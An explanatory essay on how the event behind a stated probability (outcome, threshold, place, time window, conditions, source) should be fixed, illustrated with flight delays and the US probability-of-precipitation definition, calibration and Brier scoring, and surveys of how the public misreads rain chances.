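# Specifying the event behind probabilities that AI assistants state to users

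## What must be fixed before a probability means anything

A probability is a number attached to an event, which will either happen or not. Weather services, doctors, forecasting websites and AI assistants all state probabilities that people act on, often without fully specifying the event. For example, an assistant might tell a traveller, "There is a 20% chance your flight will be late." The plane might leave the gate late but make up the time in the air, it might arrive six minutes behind the timetable, or the airline might cancel the flight. The 20% depends on which of these outcomes the word "late" covers.

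An event specification defines the outcome, the threshold at which it counts as having occurred, the place or population, the time window, the assumed conditions and the source used to check whether it occurred.

Changing just one of these parts can change the probability a lot. Suppose an assistant has a sound forecast that gives a flight a 35% chance of any delay, a 20% chance of a delay of at least 15 minutes and an 8% chance of a delay of at least an hour. The assistant could honestly give any of the three as the chance that the flight will be late. A traveller who will miss a connection if the flight is more than 40 minutes late needs a fourth figure, the chance of a delay that long, which is somewhere between 8% and 20%.

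The three figures are points on one curve. Decision analysts often describe an uncertain quantity by its cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the quantity will be no higher than each possible value. Here the curve is at 65% for a delay of zero, 80% for 14 minutes and 92% for 59 minutes. Choosing a threshold for lateness means choosing a point on this curve. Every flight that is at least an hour late is also at least 15 minutes late, so the probability of being late can never rise as the threshold rises.

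The spread can be much wider when the outcome itself is vague. One anonymous reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten estimated the chance that the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 at anywhere from about 80% down to 5%, "depending on the judging criteria". This single comment isn't evidence about forecasters in general, but it illustrates the problem.

### The parts of an event specification

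The outcome must be fixed first, because "late" can refer to leaving or to arriving. The glossary to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Airline On-Time Performance Data* defines a late flight as one "arriving or departing 15 minutes or more after the scheduled time". It counts a flight as arrived when the pilot sets the parking brake at the gate or, failing that, when the passenger door opens, so a plane that lands on time can still be late if it waits on the taxiway for a free gate. If a plane leaves the gate, returns before take-off and leaves again, the airline reports the last departure.

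The same statistics use a threshold of 15 minutes, so a flight that arrives 14 minutes after its published time is officially on time, though many travellers would call it late. An assistant also needs to state which time it is counting from. The bureau judges punctuality against the published arrival time, but its glossary defines "scheduled time of arrival" as the time when the aircraft should cross a certain point, either at landing or on the approach, so "15 minutes after schedule" alone would be slightly ambiguous.

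Place and population specify where the outcome has to happen, and to whom or what. For a flight, the place is the gate at the planned destination, so a plane diverted to another city has not arrived, even if it lands on time. The population matters when "your flight" is a journey of two flights, because the chance that at least one of them runs late is higher than the chance for either alone.

The probability of a delay depends on the time window, because flight numbers repeat and a question about "this week" can cover several departures, while a question about one date covers only one. If each of seven daily flights has a 20% chance of being at least 15 minutes late, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one is late is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. Real delays cluster in bad weather, so the true figure would be lower, though still far above 20%.

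Speakers most easily leave out conditions, since they often do not notice that they are assuming anything. The invented figures for the flight hold only if it operates and reaches its planned destination. If there is also a 3% chance that the airline cancels it, and we ignore diversions, the chance that the flight is "at least 15 minutes late or cancelled" is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.20, or 22.4%. Cancellation needs a definition too. The bureau counts a flight as cancelled if it was in the airline's reservation system during the seven days before departure and did not operate, so a flight that the airline drops ten days ahead does not count.

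Weather is another such condition. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, a guide for interviewers who elicit probabilities from experts, advised making such conditions explicit. In their example, a new product's sales depend heavily on whether the main competitor develops a similar product, so they suggested assigning probabilities separately for each case. For the flight, suppose there is a 25% chance of a storm, and the chance of a late arrival is 50% with a storm and 10% without one. The overall chance of a late arrival is then 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 20%. An assistant that assumed good weather without saying so would give 10%, which is the chance of a late arrival only if there is no storm.

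The manual also warns that if people can influence an outcome by their own decisions, the analyst should restructure the question to remove that influence. For example, "Will I miss my flight?" can't be answered with a single probability until the traveller says when they plan to leave for the airport.

The last thing to fix is the source of truth, the record that would be used to settle a disagreement about the outcome. It could be the airline's app, the airport's arrivals board or the bureau's database. The database covers only non-stop domestic flights by carriers with at least 0.5% of domestic scheduled passenger revenue, so it can't be used for a flight to Lisbon. Forecasting websites name a source in their resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question as yes or no. A traveller rarely needs the source named because the candidates mostly agree, but they can disagree when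 a delay is close to the threshold.

Fully specified, the assistant's sentence would be roughly "There is a 20% chance that tomorrow's 9:40 flight to Boston will reach its gate 15 minutes or more after the published arrival time, provided that it operates and is not diverted, going by the bureau's records." Most users wouldn't want to hear that much detail, but the assistant can settle every part without including them all in its spoken answer.

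### The clarity test

The clarity test is a way to find out if a specification is complete. An event passes if an imaginary clairvoyant could say whether it happens without asking for clarification. The clairvoyant knows every fact about the future, including every newspaper and instrument reading, but makes no judgements on anyone's behalf.

The test comes from decision analysis. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, were using it by the early 1970s. Stael von Holstein and Matheson, whose manual goes back to a 1973 version, list it in their glossary as the "Clairvoyance Test". Their example is the phrase "price of wheat in 1980". They point out that the clairvoyant could not give this price without knowing the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange and whether the buying or the selling price is meant. Their well-defined replacement is the price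 at which 10,000 bushels of wheat close on the Chicago Commodity Exchange on June 30, 1980. This version still omits the kind of wheat, which was on their own list. The exchange's rules might have supplied it, but the omission shows that people who know the test well can still leave a gap in their wording.

Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, a survey of the field, wrote that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about", whatever we then say about it. This is useful because probabilities can differ for two reasons. For Stael von Holstein and Matheson, a probability encodes a person's information, so two people with different information can give different probabilities for the same event without either being at fault. That is a real disagreement, which evidence can narrow. But if one says 35% and the other 8% because they mean different things by "late", they may not disagree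 at all.

"Your flight will be late" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether "late" refers to departure or arrival, how long a delay counts, and how to treat a cancellation. The long version above passes, or comes close enough for any decision a traveller is likely to face. No description outside mathematics is complete, but someone with a four-hour layover doesn't need to distinguish a 14-minute delay from a 15-minute one.

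Failures to specify an event often come to light only when someone tries to score the prediction. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed predictions about AI made that January. One was that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a wave of news about AI proofs, the forecaster decided that this prediction had plainly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous. At least as the post words it, the prediction would leave a clairvoyant asking whether acceptance counts or only publication, which journals are the top ones, and how much of the work people may have done.

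An event can pass the clarity test and still be the wrong one. Suppose the pilot sets the brake 14 minutes after the published time, and then a fault in the boarding bridge keeps everyone on board for another half hour. The clairvoyant would say the flight was on time by the bureau's definition, even if the traveller missed a connection. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a specification misaligned when it fails to cover what the person asking cares about, even if it is unambiguous. The clarity test detects ambiguity but not misalignment, because the clairvoyant does not know what the traveller wants.

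### The reference class

A probability can also be read as a frequency, such as the 20% of flights like this one that arrive at least 15 minutes late. The full set of cases, here all flights like this one, is the reference class. When a speaker states a probability for a single case without naming the reference class, listeners tend to supply their own.

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) describe a psychiatrist who prescribed the antidepressant Prozac. At first he told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, such as impotence or a lack of desire, and many became anxious. Later he told them instead that out of every ten people he prescribed it to, three to five had sexual problems. This seemed to put patients more at ease, and he realized he had never checked how they had understood the earlier version. It turned out that many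 had expected something to go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

The psychiatrist meant a percentage of patients, but his patients thought he meant a percentage of their own encounters. He was telling them that half or more of patients would have no such problem at all, while they understood that every patient was sure to have trouble sometimes. Gigerenzer and colleagues observe that such misunderstandings are likely to go unnoticed, and this one lasted until the psychiatrist happened to ask. They found a similar confusion over forecasts of rain.

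The Prozac story is a clinician's recollection, with no count of how many patients misunderstood and no comparison group. It shows that the confusion can occur in a setting where it matters, but not how common it is.

Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that experts should always state the reference class. Stael von Holstein and Matheson reasonably define probability without one, as the degree of belief that a person attaches to the occurrence of an event. A person can hold a degree of belief about tomorrow's 9:40 to Boston without thinking of any other flight. Gigerenzer and colleagues make the good point that even forecasters who mean their numbers this way have their accuracy measured over a class of cases. In practice, stating the class and specifying the event often prevent the same misreadings. "A 30–50% chance that you will have a sexual problem at some point while taking this drug"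 names no class, but it too would have made the patients' reading hard to sustain. Stating the class also gives people a picture that most find easy to hold in mind, a number of patients out of ten.

The speaker's choice of class also matters. Tomorrow's flight belongs to the classes of all flights to Boston, morning flights in winter, and this airline's flights on days when snow is expected. The share of late arrivals may be quite different in each class, and an assistant that says "flights like yours" hasn't specified which one it means.

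### Event probability, stated confidence and quoted frequency

Three sorts of percentage turn up in an assistant's answers, often in the same form of words.

The probabilities discussed so far are of events in the world, such as the plane reaching the gate at least 15 minutes late. What happens to the plane determines whether the event occurred.

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its own answer is correct. If the traveller asks which terminal the flight uses, the assistant might reply, "Terminal B, and I'm 90% sure." The terminal is already settled, so the 90% describes how reliable the assistant is. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence should be right.

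Confidence in an answer implies a probability for the event when the answer is a yes-or-no forecast. An assistant that answers "no, it won't be late" with 80% confidence has implied a 20% probability of lateness, provided that "late" has the same meaning in both statements. But in "there's a 20% chance of a delay, and I'm 90% confident in that", the confidence is in the estimate, not in a forecast. The clairvoyant could report whether the plane was late but not whether "20%" was correct, because no single landing makes it correct. The assistant may mean that further information is unlikely to change its estimate much, in which case it would be better to tell the traveller that plainly.

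A frequency quoted from a study or a database describes cases already observed. Suppose, to invent another figure, that 17% of last winter's flights on a route arrived at least 15 minutes late. To turn that into a forecast for tomorrow, the assistant has to assume that tomorrow's flight resembles those flights in the ways that matter, and with a storm on the way it may not. An assistant that reports the 17% as "your chance of a delay" makes that assumption without saying so. The psychiatrist's figure likewise described his patients as a group, and a new patient who differed from them could have had a quite different probability.

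### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters check probabilities against outcomes in two main ways. The first is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events they give a 30% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. The second is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

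Both measures require a 1 or a 0 for each forecast, which can't be assigned without specifying the event. Suppose the assistant gave a 20% chance of a delay and the plane arrived 22 minutes late. If the event was a delay of at least 15 minutes, the score is (0.20 − 1)², or 0.64. If it was a delay of at least an hour, the score is (0.20 − 0)², or 0.04.

The same thing would happen across many flights, for example if the assistant said "20% chance of being late" for each of 100 flights and their delays matched the proportions in the invented example.

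| Meaning of "late" | Late flights out of 100 | Brier score of saying 20% every time | Brier score of stating the true frequency every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any delay | 35 | 0.250 | 0.228 |
| At least 15 minutes | 20 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| At least an hour | 8 | 0.088 | 0.074 |

The assistant was perfectly calibrated if the event is a delay of at least 15 minutes. Its figure was far too low if any delay counts, and two and a half times the actual risk if only delays of an hour count. If a forecaster always states the probability *p* and the event happens with frequency *f*, the average Brier score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)². The first term depends only on how often the event happens, and the second is the penalty for poor calibration.

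The lowest score in the third column is for delays of an hour, even though the 20% was badly wrong for them. The first term is small for rare events, so even a poor forecast of them can score well. Two Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same events, and anyone who can choose afterwards what "late" meant can change how good the forecaster appears.

Measured in this way, AI forecasters have improved quickly. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy, led one leaderboard with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. That gap has probably closed since, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. On the forecasting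 website Metaculus, which uses a different scoring scale, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in summer 2026 by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The bots earned those results on questions whose events other people had already defined. A traveller's question comes with no such definition, so an assistant that forecasts equally well could still answer "20%" to someone who cares only about delays of at least an hour, which have a probability of 8%.

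## Chance of rain: the official event and how the public reads it

People probably encounter the chance of rain more often than any other probability. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, cite a national survey in which American adults saw almost four weather forecasts a day on average. US forecasters have attached percentages to rain nationwide since 1965, and the government officially defines the event. Researchers have spent decades asking the public what the percentage means. Rain is therefore a good case for studying what happens when the speaker has defined an event but most listeners have never heard the definition.

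### The official definition

The National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, defines the probability of precipitation (PoP) as the likelihood of a measurable amount of precipitation "at any given point in the forecast area" during a stated period. Its explainer *Precipitation Probability* sets a measurable amount at 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) and counts snow by the water it would melt into. If the forecast for a county gives a 40% chance of rain this afternoon, the event is that at least 0.01 inch falls at a given place in the county between noon and 6 p.m.

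The official definition specifies the outcome, the threshold, the place and the time window. A rain gauge reading determines whether the event occurred. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) notes that observers at the time measured rain at only one official gauge in each forecast area. The amount of rain above the threshold and its duration don't matter, so a brief shower that just reaches 0.01 inch counts as much as a day-long downpour.

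The phrase "any given point" means a point that the listener picks, such as their own house, but it is easy to misread. In ordinary English, "if it rains at any point in the county" usually means "if it rains anywhere in the county", which is a different and often more probable event. The agency's explainer omits "given" from its example of a 40% chance of rain "at any point in the county".

In *What Does the "Probability of Precipitation" Mean?*, a note for the agency's forecasters, Schaefer and Livingston (1988) quote its operations manual, which calls a PoP "meaningless" unless the forecast makes the time period clear.

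### How the percentage combines chance and coverage

A forecaster can reach the same PoP from very different expectations about the weather. Suppose a county has ten rain gauges and the forecast is 30% on each of 100 days. On 60 of those days, showers wet five of the ten gauges, and on the other 40 days every gauge stays dry. The gauges record 300 wet readings out of 1,000, so each gauge is wet on 30 of the 100 days on average. The 30% is the 60% chance of rain somewhere in the county multiplied by the 50% of the county that gets wet when it rains.

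Schaefer and Livingston derive this for any number of gauges. Give each gauge a variable that equals 1 if the gauge records measurable rain during the period and 0 if it does not. The expected value of that variable is the probability of rain at the gauge, and PoP is the average of these probabilities over all the gauges. But the average of the variables themselves is just the share of gauges that get wet, so PoP is also the expected share of the area that gets wet. On a dry day that share is zero, so only the chance of rain somewhere, and the coverage when it comes, contribute to it:

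PoP = chance of rain somewhere in the area × expected share of the area covered if it rains

| Kind of day | Chance of rain somewhere | Share covered if it rains | PoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showers may or may not form | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Scattered showers are certain | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| A broad band of rain may miss the area | 30% | 100% | 30% |

If rain is equally likely everywhere in the county, someone planning a picnic in one park faces a 30% chance of rain on each of the three days. A contractor with crews painting roofs all over the county wants to know the chance of rain somewhere in the county, which is 60%, 100% or 30% depending on the day, but can't work out which from the published PoP.

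The formula also reconciles two official statements that seem to conflict. The agency's explainer warns that a 40% chance of rain does not mean that rain will cover 40% of the area. Schaefer and Livingston write that a forecaster who gives 30% expects 30% of the area to get rain, but they mean an average over many forecasts. In the last row of the table, rain covers either the whole county or none of it, so it never covers exactly 30%.

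The agency's forecasters can describe the same PoP with words that express uncertainty or words that describe coverage. For 30% to 50% they can write "chance" or "scattered", and for 60% or 70% they can write "likely" or "numerous". "A chance of showers" and "scattered showers" may therefore stand for the same percentage, the first because forecasters are unsure whether showers will occur and the second because they expect showers in only part of the area.

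Averaging over an area hides differences within it. Winkler and Murphy point out that an average of 50% could mean 50% everywhere, or certain rain in half the area and none in the other half. They mention a city next to a mountain range as a place where the chances might differ. An official figure that is correct as an average for such a place may be wrong for nearly everyone there.

### From hours to a day

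Weather apps often show a chance of rain for each hour. If an app shows 10% for each of ten hours, the chance of rain at some time in those ten hours depends on how rain in one hour is related to rain in the others, which the app doesn't show.

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of rain for each of ten hours. If a single weather system will either rain on the user the whole time or miss entirely, the chance of rain over the whole period is also 10%. If the hours are independent, the chance that all ten stay dry is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of rain is about 65%. If the forecaster is certain that one brief shower will pass but has no idea in which hour, the chance for the period is 100%. Real weather mostly falls between the first two cases, since a wet hour makes rain in the next hour more likely.

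Drizzle that leaves 0.004 inch in each of three hours is below the threshold for measurable rain in every hour, but the total of 0.012 inch counts as rain for the period.

An assistant can't work out a daily chance of rain from hourly ones without knowing how the hours are related. If it reports the highest hourly figure, it assumes that any rain that day will include rain in that hour. If it multiplies the hourly chances of no rain to get the chance of a dry day, it assumes that the hours are independent. The safe course is to use the forecaster's own figure for the period the user cares about. An assistant can't work out hourly figures from a longer period's figure either, because a 30% chance over twelve hours is compatible with 30% in every hour, or with 30% in one hour and almost 0% in the rest.

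### What forecasters themselves mean

Even professionals have never fully agreed on what event a chance of rain refers to. Schaefer and Livingston quote a mathematician who asked colleagues in the 1960s what the official percentages meant. Those who knew probability theory often answered "nothing". A small sample of atmospheric scientists and meteorologists did not agree on an answer, and one distinguished researcher thought the event was rain somewhere in the forecast area.

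Winkler and Murphy report a questionnaire that almost 700 National Weather Service forecasters answered in the early 1970s. Only 40.1% preferred the official definition, while 35.6% preferred the probability of rain somewhere in the area, 14.5% preferred expected coverage and the rest gave other answers. Forecasters who preferred another definition may still have known the official one, but the answers also indicated that forecasters sometimes used other definitions when preparing forecasts. If so, the public was getting probabilities of different events under the same name.

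Winkler and Murphy then tested whether forecasters could handle several events at once. From November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters in St Louis produced 771 sets of forecasts with written definitions in front of them. They gave separate probabilities for rain at particular gauges, for the average point in the area and for at least one of twenty gauges, along with the expected coverage. Their point and coverage forecasts were accurate and consistent with one another, but rain fell somewhere in the area considerably more often, on average, than they forecast. They were used to issuing point forecasts, and their good calibration did not extend to this closely related event.

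The confusion has lasted. *Through the Eyes of the Experts* (Stewart, Williams and colleagues, 2016) is the full report of a survey that had drawn on more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters when it was first presented in 2014. Respondents gave varied definitions of PoP and were highly confident in them. Some definitions differed because respondents split a 12-hour probability into shorter periods, and others because they extended a figure for one point to a wider area. Of the online respondents, 43% saw little or no consistency in how the profession defines PoP, and only 8% thought the profession used the definition consistently. Respondents guessed that 22% of the public understood it, though it is unclear what they counted as understanding.

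Explanations for the public often add to the confusion. ABC57's *Rain chances confusion*, a television station's response to a viral TikTok video, describes PoP as the chance of rain or snow at a specific point, usually South Bend, Indiana. It treats the idea that PoP combines the forecaster's confidence with the area covered as a rival view. By the formula above, that combination is a way to calculate the chance at a typical point, so the two views largely agree. BGR's *What The Percent Chance On A Weather Forecast Really Means* tells readers that a 45% chance of sun in New York City is the chance that the whole city will be sunny, and that rain works the same way. It then quotes the official definition, which concerns a single point. When scattered showers are certain to cover 30% of an area, the PoP is 30%, but the chance that the whole area gets wet is zero.

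Forecasters may also have a reason to publish a number other than their best estimate. In UGA Extension's *Probability of precipitation graphic*, a University of Georgia climatologist reports having heard that the Weather Channel shows 20% whenever there is any chance of rain, so that viewers are prepared. The climatologist also once studied National Weather Service staff and found that, when unsure, they most often forecast about 30%, because this gave them the lowest total error in their performance grades. The first story is hearsay and the study is many years old, but both suggest that defining the event clearly won't help much if forecasters adjust the number for other purposes.

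Definitions also vary between countries. According to Juanchich and Sirota, the UK's Met Office derives its percentage mainly from the share of computer simulations in which at least 1 mm of rain falls anywhere in the area. That threshold is about four times the American one. Juanchich and Sirota cite the National Weather Service for the same description, although its definition refers to a given point. Evidently, even researchers who study how the public misreads PoP can fail to distinguish rain at a given point from rain anywhere in an area.

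Gigerenzer and colleagues found worse explanations of rain probabilities in Europe in the early 2000s. The Dutch weather institute said on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but its table showed that a higher percentage also meant rain in more of the country. The website of Sirmione, an Italian lake town, correctly stated that a 70% chance of rain does not mean rain for 70% of the time or in 70% of the region, but then defined it as the chance of rain "somewhere in this region".

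### The Eugene experiment

By the late 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from public forecasts because earlier surveys had suggested that people misunderstood them. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) questioned this argument in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. As far as they knew, nobody had checked whether people understood forecasts in words any better. They also noted that the surveys had tested whether people misread the event, but not whether they misread the probability.

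Seventy-nine people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students who had answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper, filled out a questionnaire. For one question, they chose what a 30% precipitation forecast means: rain for 30% of the period, a 30% chance of rain at any one particular point, a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, or rain over 30% of the area if it rains at all. Only 39% chose rain at a particular point, which is the official event, and 56% chose rain somewhere in the area.

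People understood verbal forecasts no better. When asked what "precipitation is likely today" means, 28% chose rain at a particular point, 44% chose rain somewhere in the area, and the rest divided equally between rain throughout the day and rain over the entire area. The difference between this 28% and the 39% for the numerical forecast was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that numbers make the event clearer, but it also doesn't support the idea that they make it less clear.

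The respondents did much better on the probability itself. For a 20% forecast, 65% of them correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain. Another 21% chose rain on "exactly" two of ten such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". For an 80% forecast, 90% chose correctly. That question was easy for about half the respondents, because the right answer repeated the 80%. The right answer for the others was "a 20% chance of no precipitation", and 87% of them chose it, which is better evidence of understanding.

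Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample does not represent any wider population. Their trial runs of an earlier questionnaire in four other cities also gave rather different results, with 51% of 236 people choosing the point event and 43% the area event. So the Eugene study gives good reason to think that many people misunderstand the event, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

Later surveys with nearly the same question found many more mistakes. *A Composite Look at Weather Surveys* (Van Bussum, 1999) pooled the Eugene answers with those from surveys in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Juneau, Alaska.

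| What the percentage means | Murphy and colleagues (79 people) | Van Bussum's pool (833 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain for that share of the time | 3% | 1.2% |
| That chance of rain at a particular point (official) | 39% | 15.0% |
| That chance of rain somewhere in the area | 56% | 80.9% |
| Rain over that share of the area | 3% | 2.9% |

Without the Eugene respondents, only about 12% of the pool chose the official event. None of these surveys used a random sample. Van Bussum mentions a suspicion that people avoided the correct option because it alone included the words "for example, your house" in brackets. But the Eugene questionnaire included the same bracketed words, and 39% of its respondents chose that option.

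Van Bussum finds it encouraging that most people chose the area event, rain somewhere in the area, which he considers the closest to the official one. The probabilities of the two events can still differ widely. In his example, the chances of rain at three sites in Sacramento are 30%, 40% and 50%, so the PoP for the area is their average, 40%. The chance of rain at one or more of the sites is at least 50%, and could be much higher. Someone who reads a 30% PoP as the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and expects showers to cover half of it, will put the chance at their own house at 15%, when it is actually 30%.

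### Days, hours and regions

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues looked for a different mistake by asking 750 people in public places in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. They offered three readings: rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, rain for 30% of the time, and rain in 30% of the region. They counted the first as correct. Under the other two, rain is certain, and only how long it lasts or where it falls is uncertain.

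About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days" and about a quarter chose "time". In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, between a fifth and a third chose "days", and "time" was the most common choice. Respondents in those four cities also most often picked "days" as the least appropriate reading. One respondent in Milan said that "a percentage of days is most absurd".

The researchers chose the cities because their residents had seen such forecasts for different lengths of time. New York's mass media had carried rain percentages since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s, while those in Milan and Athens did not use them. If people learned the meaning from exposure, the share choosing "days" should have fallen in that order, but only New York fitted the pattern. Across individuals, the proportion of life spent with such forecasts correlated at just 0.2 with choosing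 "days", so people can evidently hear a percentage for decades without learning what it refers to.

When the researchers asked people to explain the forecast in their own words, many simply restated it. Others thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, or that the number described the amount of rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds were black.

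Several later surveys found similar confusion. *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), a University of Washington press release about experiments on clearer wording, reported that about half of people understand the forecast. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, studied 1,337 people in Britain and the United States and found that most misread it. About three in ten thought the percentage was the share of the time it would rain, and about two in ten thought it was the share of the region that would get rain.

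Juanchich and Sirota recount that Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) asked the American public about a 60% forecast in two ways. From one list of options, 29% chose the correct answer, and 19% did so from a second list with different wording. Only 7% were right both times, compared with about 5.5% expected if the two answers were unrelated. So most people who chose the correct answer once probably had no settled understanding of the event, and the same may be true of many who chose a wrong one.

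The most recent large poll, by YouGov in April 2023, had a more encouraging result. It asked 1,000 American adults about a forecast of "Precipitation: 80%", and 63% chose the answer that YouGov counted as correct, "There is an 80% probability that it will rain tomorrow in your area". The share was 88% among people aged 65 and over but only 41% among those under 30. However, this answer mostly repeats the forecast, and "in your area" could mean at the respondent's house or anywhere nearby. The poll shows that most people don't mistake the percentage for a share of the area or of the day, but it doesn't show that they know which event the percentage describes.

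### Event or reference class?

Murphy and colleagues attribute the confusion to forecasts that rarely specify the event. In their view, people know what 30% means but not what it is 30% of. Murphy and Winkler had earlier explained probability in terms of a single situation rather than a class of days. They wrote that a forecaster who says 30% should be indifferent between three dollars for certain and ten dollars if measurable rain falls.

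Gigerenzer and colleagues agree that the number itself causes little trouble. They think people don't know which reference class it applies to. Forecasters mean a percentage of days, while the public may think of hours or places, much as the psychiatrist's patients thought of their own sexual encounters.

The two sets of results seem to conflict, because hardly anyone in Eugene chose "time" but it was the most popular answer in four European cities. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that students may differ from the general public, or that the two popular options in Eugene attracted people because they were longer and more carefully explained. The choice of options probably also matters because "rain on 30% of days like tomorrow" leaves open where the rain has to fall. Someone who thinks the forecast means rain anywhere in the area could choose it and be marked correct in New York, but would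 be marked wrong in Eugene. If we also count the people in Eugene who took the forecast as a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, the share who were right rises from 39% to 95%.

The surveys measured different mistakes. People can misunderstand where rain has to fall for the event to occur, and they can think the percentage describes how long it will rain or how large an area will get rain. Stating the reference class helps with the second mistake but does little to correct the first.

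The event seems to be more basic than the reference class. Counting the rainy days among "days like tomorrow" requires first defining a rainy day by a minimum amount of rain, a place and a time period. The class needs defining too, since any single event belongs to many classes, as *Warm (for Winter)* (2022), a paper on how people infer comparison classes, points out. "Days like tomorrow" could mean days with the same pressure pattern or all days in the same month.

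In a 2016 study, Juanchich and Sirota found that stating the reference class improved people's understanding of a forecast only when the forecast also specified the target area. This fits the view that a reference class is useful only once the event is clear. They also found that replacing percentages with words did not help, which agrees with the Eugene result.

In practice the two schools give much the same advice. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met Office, concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities and generally make better decisions with them, provided that forecasters present them well. It draws on an earlier review by Ripberger and colleagues that identified 327 relevant studies. Mylne recommends defining the event clearly, and treats this as the same thing as defining the reference class.

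### How much depends on the answer options

Juanchich and Sirota (2018) examined whether earlier surveys had underestimated how well the public understands the chance of rain. They suspected that people rejected "30% of the days like tomorrow" because the wording is awkward, even if they had roughly the right idea. In their study, 92 Americans rated five possible readings and found this one the hardest to understand and imagine, the least useful and the least correct. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible.

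The researchers then wrote a new correct option, which described rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". An ensemble is a set of computer simulations that start from slightly different conditions. Among 114 other Americans, 59% chose this option, 20% chose "region", 10% chose "time" and 12% wrote their own answer. Excluding the written answers, 67% were correct, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used "days like tomorrow".

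That is a substantial gain from changing one option, and it suggests that the earlier figures partly measured people's reactions to the wording. But the old wording was tested on a separate sample in an earlier survey, so respondents were not randomly assigned to the two wordings. Both samples came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the new respondents were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

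There is also some doubt about what the new option measures. In a pilot study, 121 people said what they thought each reading counted. For the new option, 60% chose simulations, but 29% chose forecasters. Some of those who later gave the "correct" answer may therefore have believed that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, which is a known mistake.

The new option also doesn't specify where the rain must fall. Another question did offer a 3 in 10 chance of rain "on one specific place in the state", which is close to the official event. Answers to it barely correlated with answers to the other questions, so the researchers concluded that it was measuring something else and left it out of their analysis. They may have been right, but as a result the 67% is no evidence about whether people confuse a point with an area, the mistake that Murphy and colleagues found.

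When another question asked more directly whether rain was certain, 73% correctly said that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter thought that it certainly would and that only the place or time was in doubt. This is probably the best single estimate from the study, because the question relies less on technical wording. It suggests that belief in certain rain is common among such respondents, though still a minority view.

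### Does the misreading change what people do?

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 55.9% for those who chose "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". The differences are small, even though the last two groups supposedly thought rain was certain.

One explanation is that many people had no firm reading until the researcher asked for one. Another is that the errand was a poor test, because the walker has roughly the same reason to take an umbrella under all three readings. If it will rain for 30% of the day at unknown times, someone who steps outside at a given moment has a 30% chance of meeting rain, and a somewhat higher chance over an hour. If it will rain in 30% of the region at unknown places, the walker's street has about a 30% chance of getting rain. On the official reading,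 the chance of rain on the street at some time in the day is 30%, and the chance during the errand is a little lower.

The two readings would lead to different decisions for someone who needs the whole day to stay dry. Given a 30% chance of rain, a couple planning an outdoor wedding would see a 70% chance of success on the "days" reading and none on the "time" reading. Juanchich and Sirota give the hypothetical example of a farmer who takes a 20% forecast to mean certain rain, puts off the harvest and loses part of the crop. A better experiment would use this kind of decision. The umbrella question also can't detect the mistake from Eugene, because none of the three options distinguishes a point from an area.

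People seem to get by without knowing the definition when they make everyday choices. In Van Bussum's pool of 1,018 answers, about a third of people would start to change their plans at a chance of 30% to 50%, another third at 60% or 70%, and most of the rest at 80% or more. They treat a higher number as a better reason to act, which is usually enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

### From weather forecasts to an assistant's answers

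When an assistant takes its rain figure from a weather service, that figure is the probability of the event the service has defined. If one source gives the chance of 0.01 inch of rain at a point and another gives the chance of 1 mm anywhere in a region, their average is not the probability of either event. An assistant that says only "30%" will leave most users to assume a place and time period themselves, as broadcasters have for decades.

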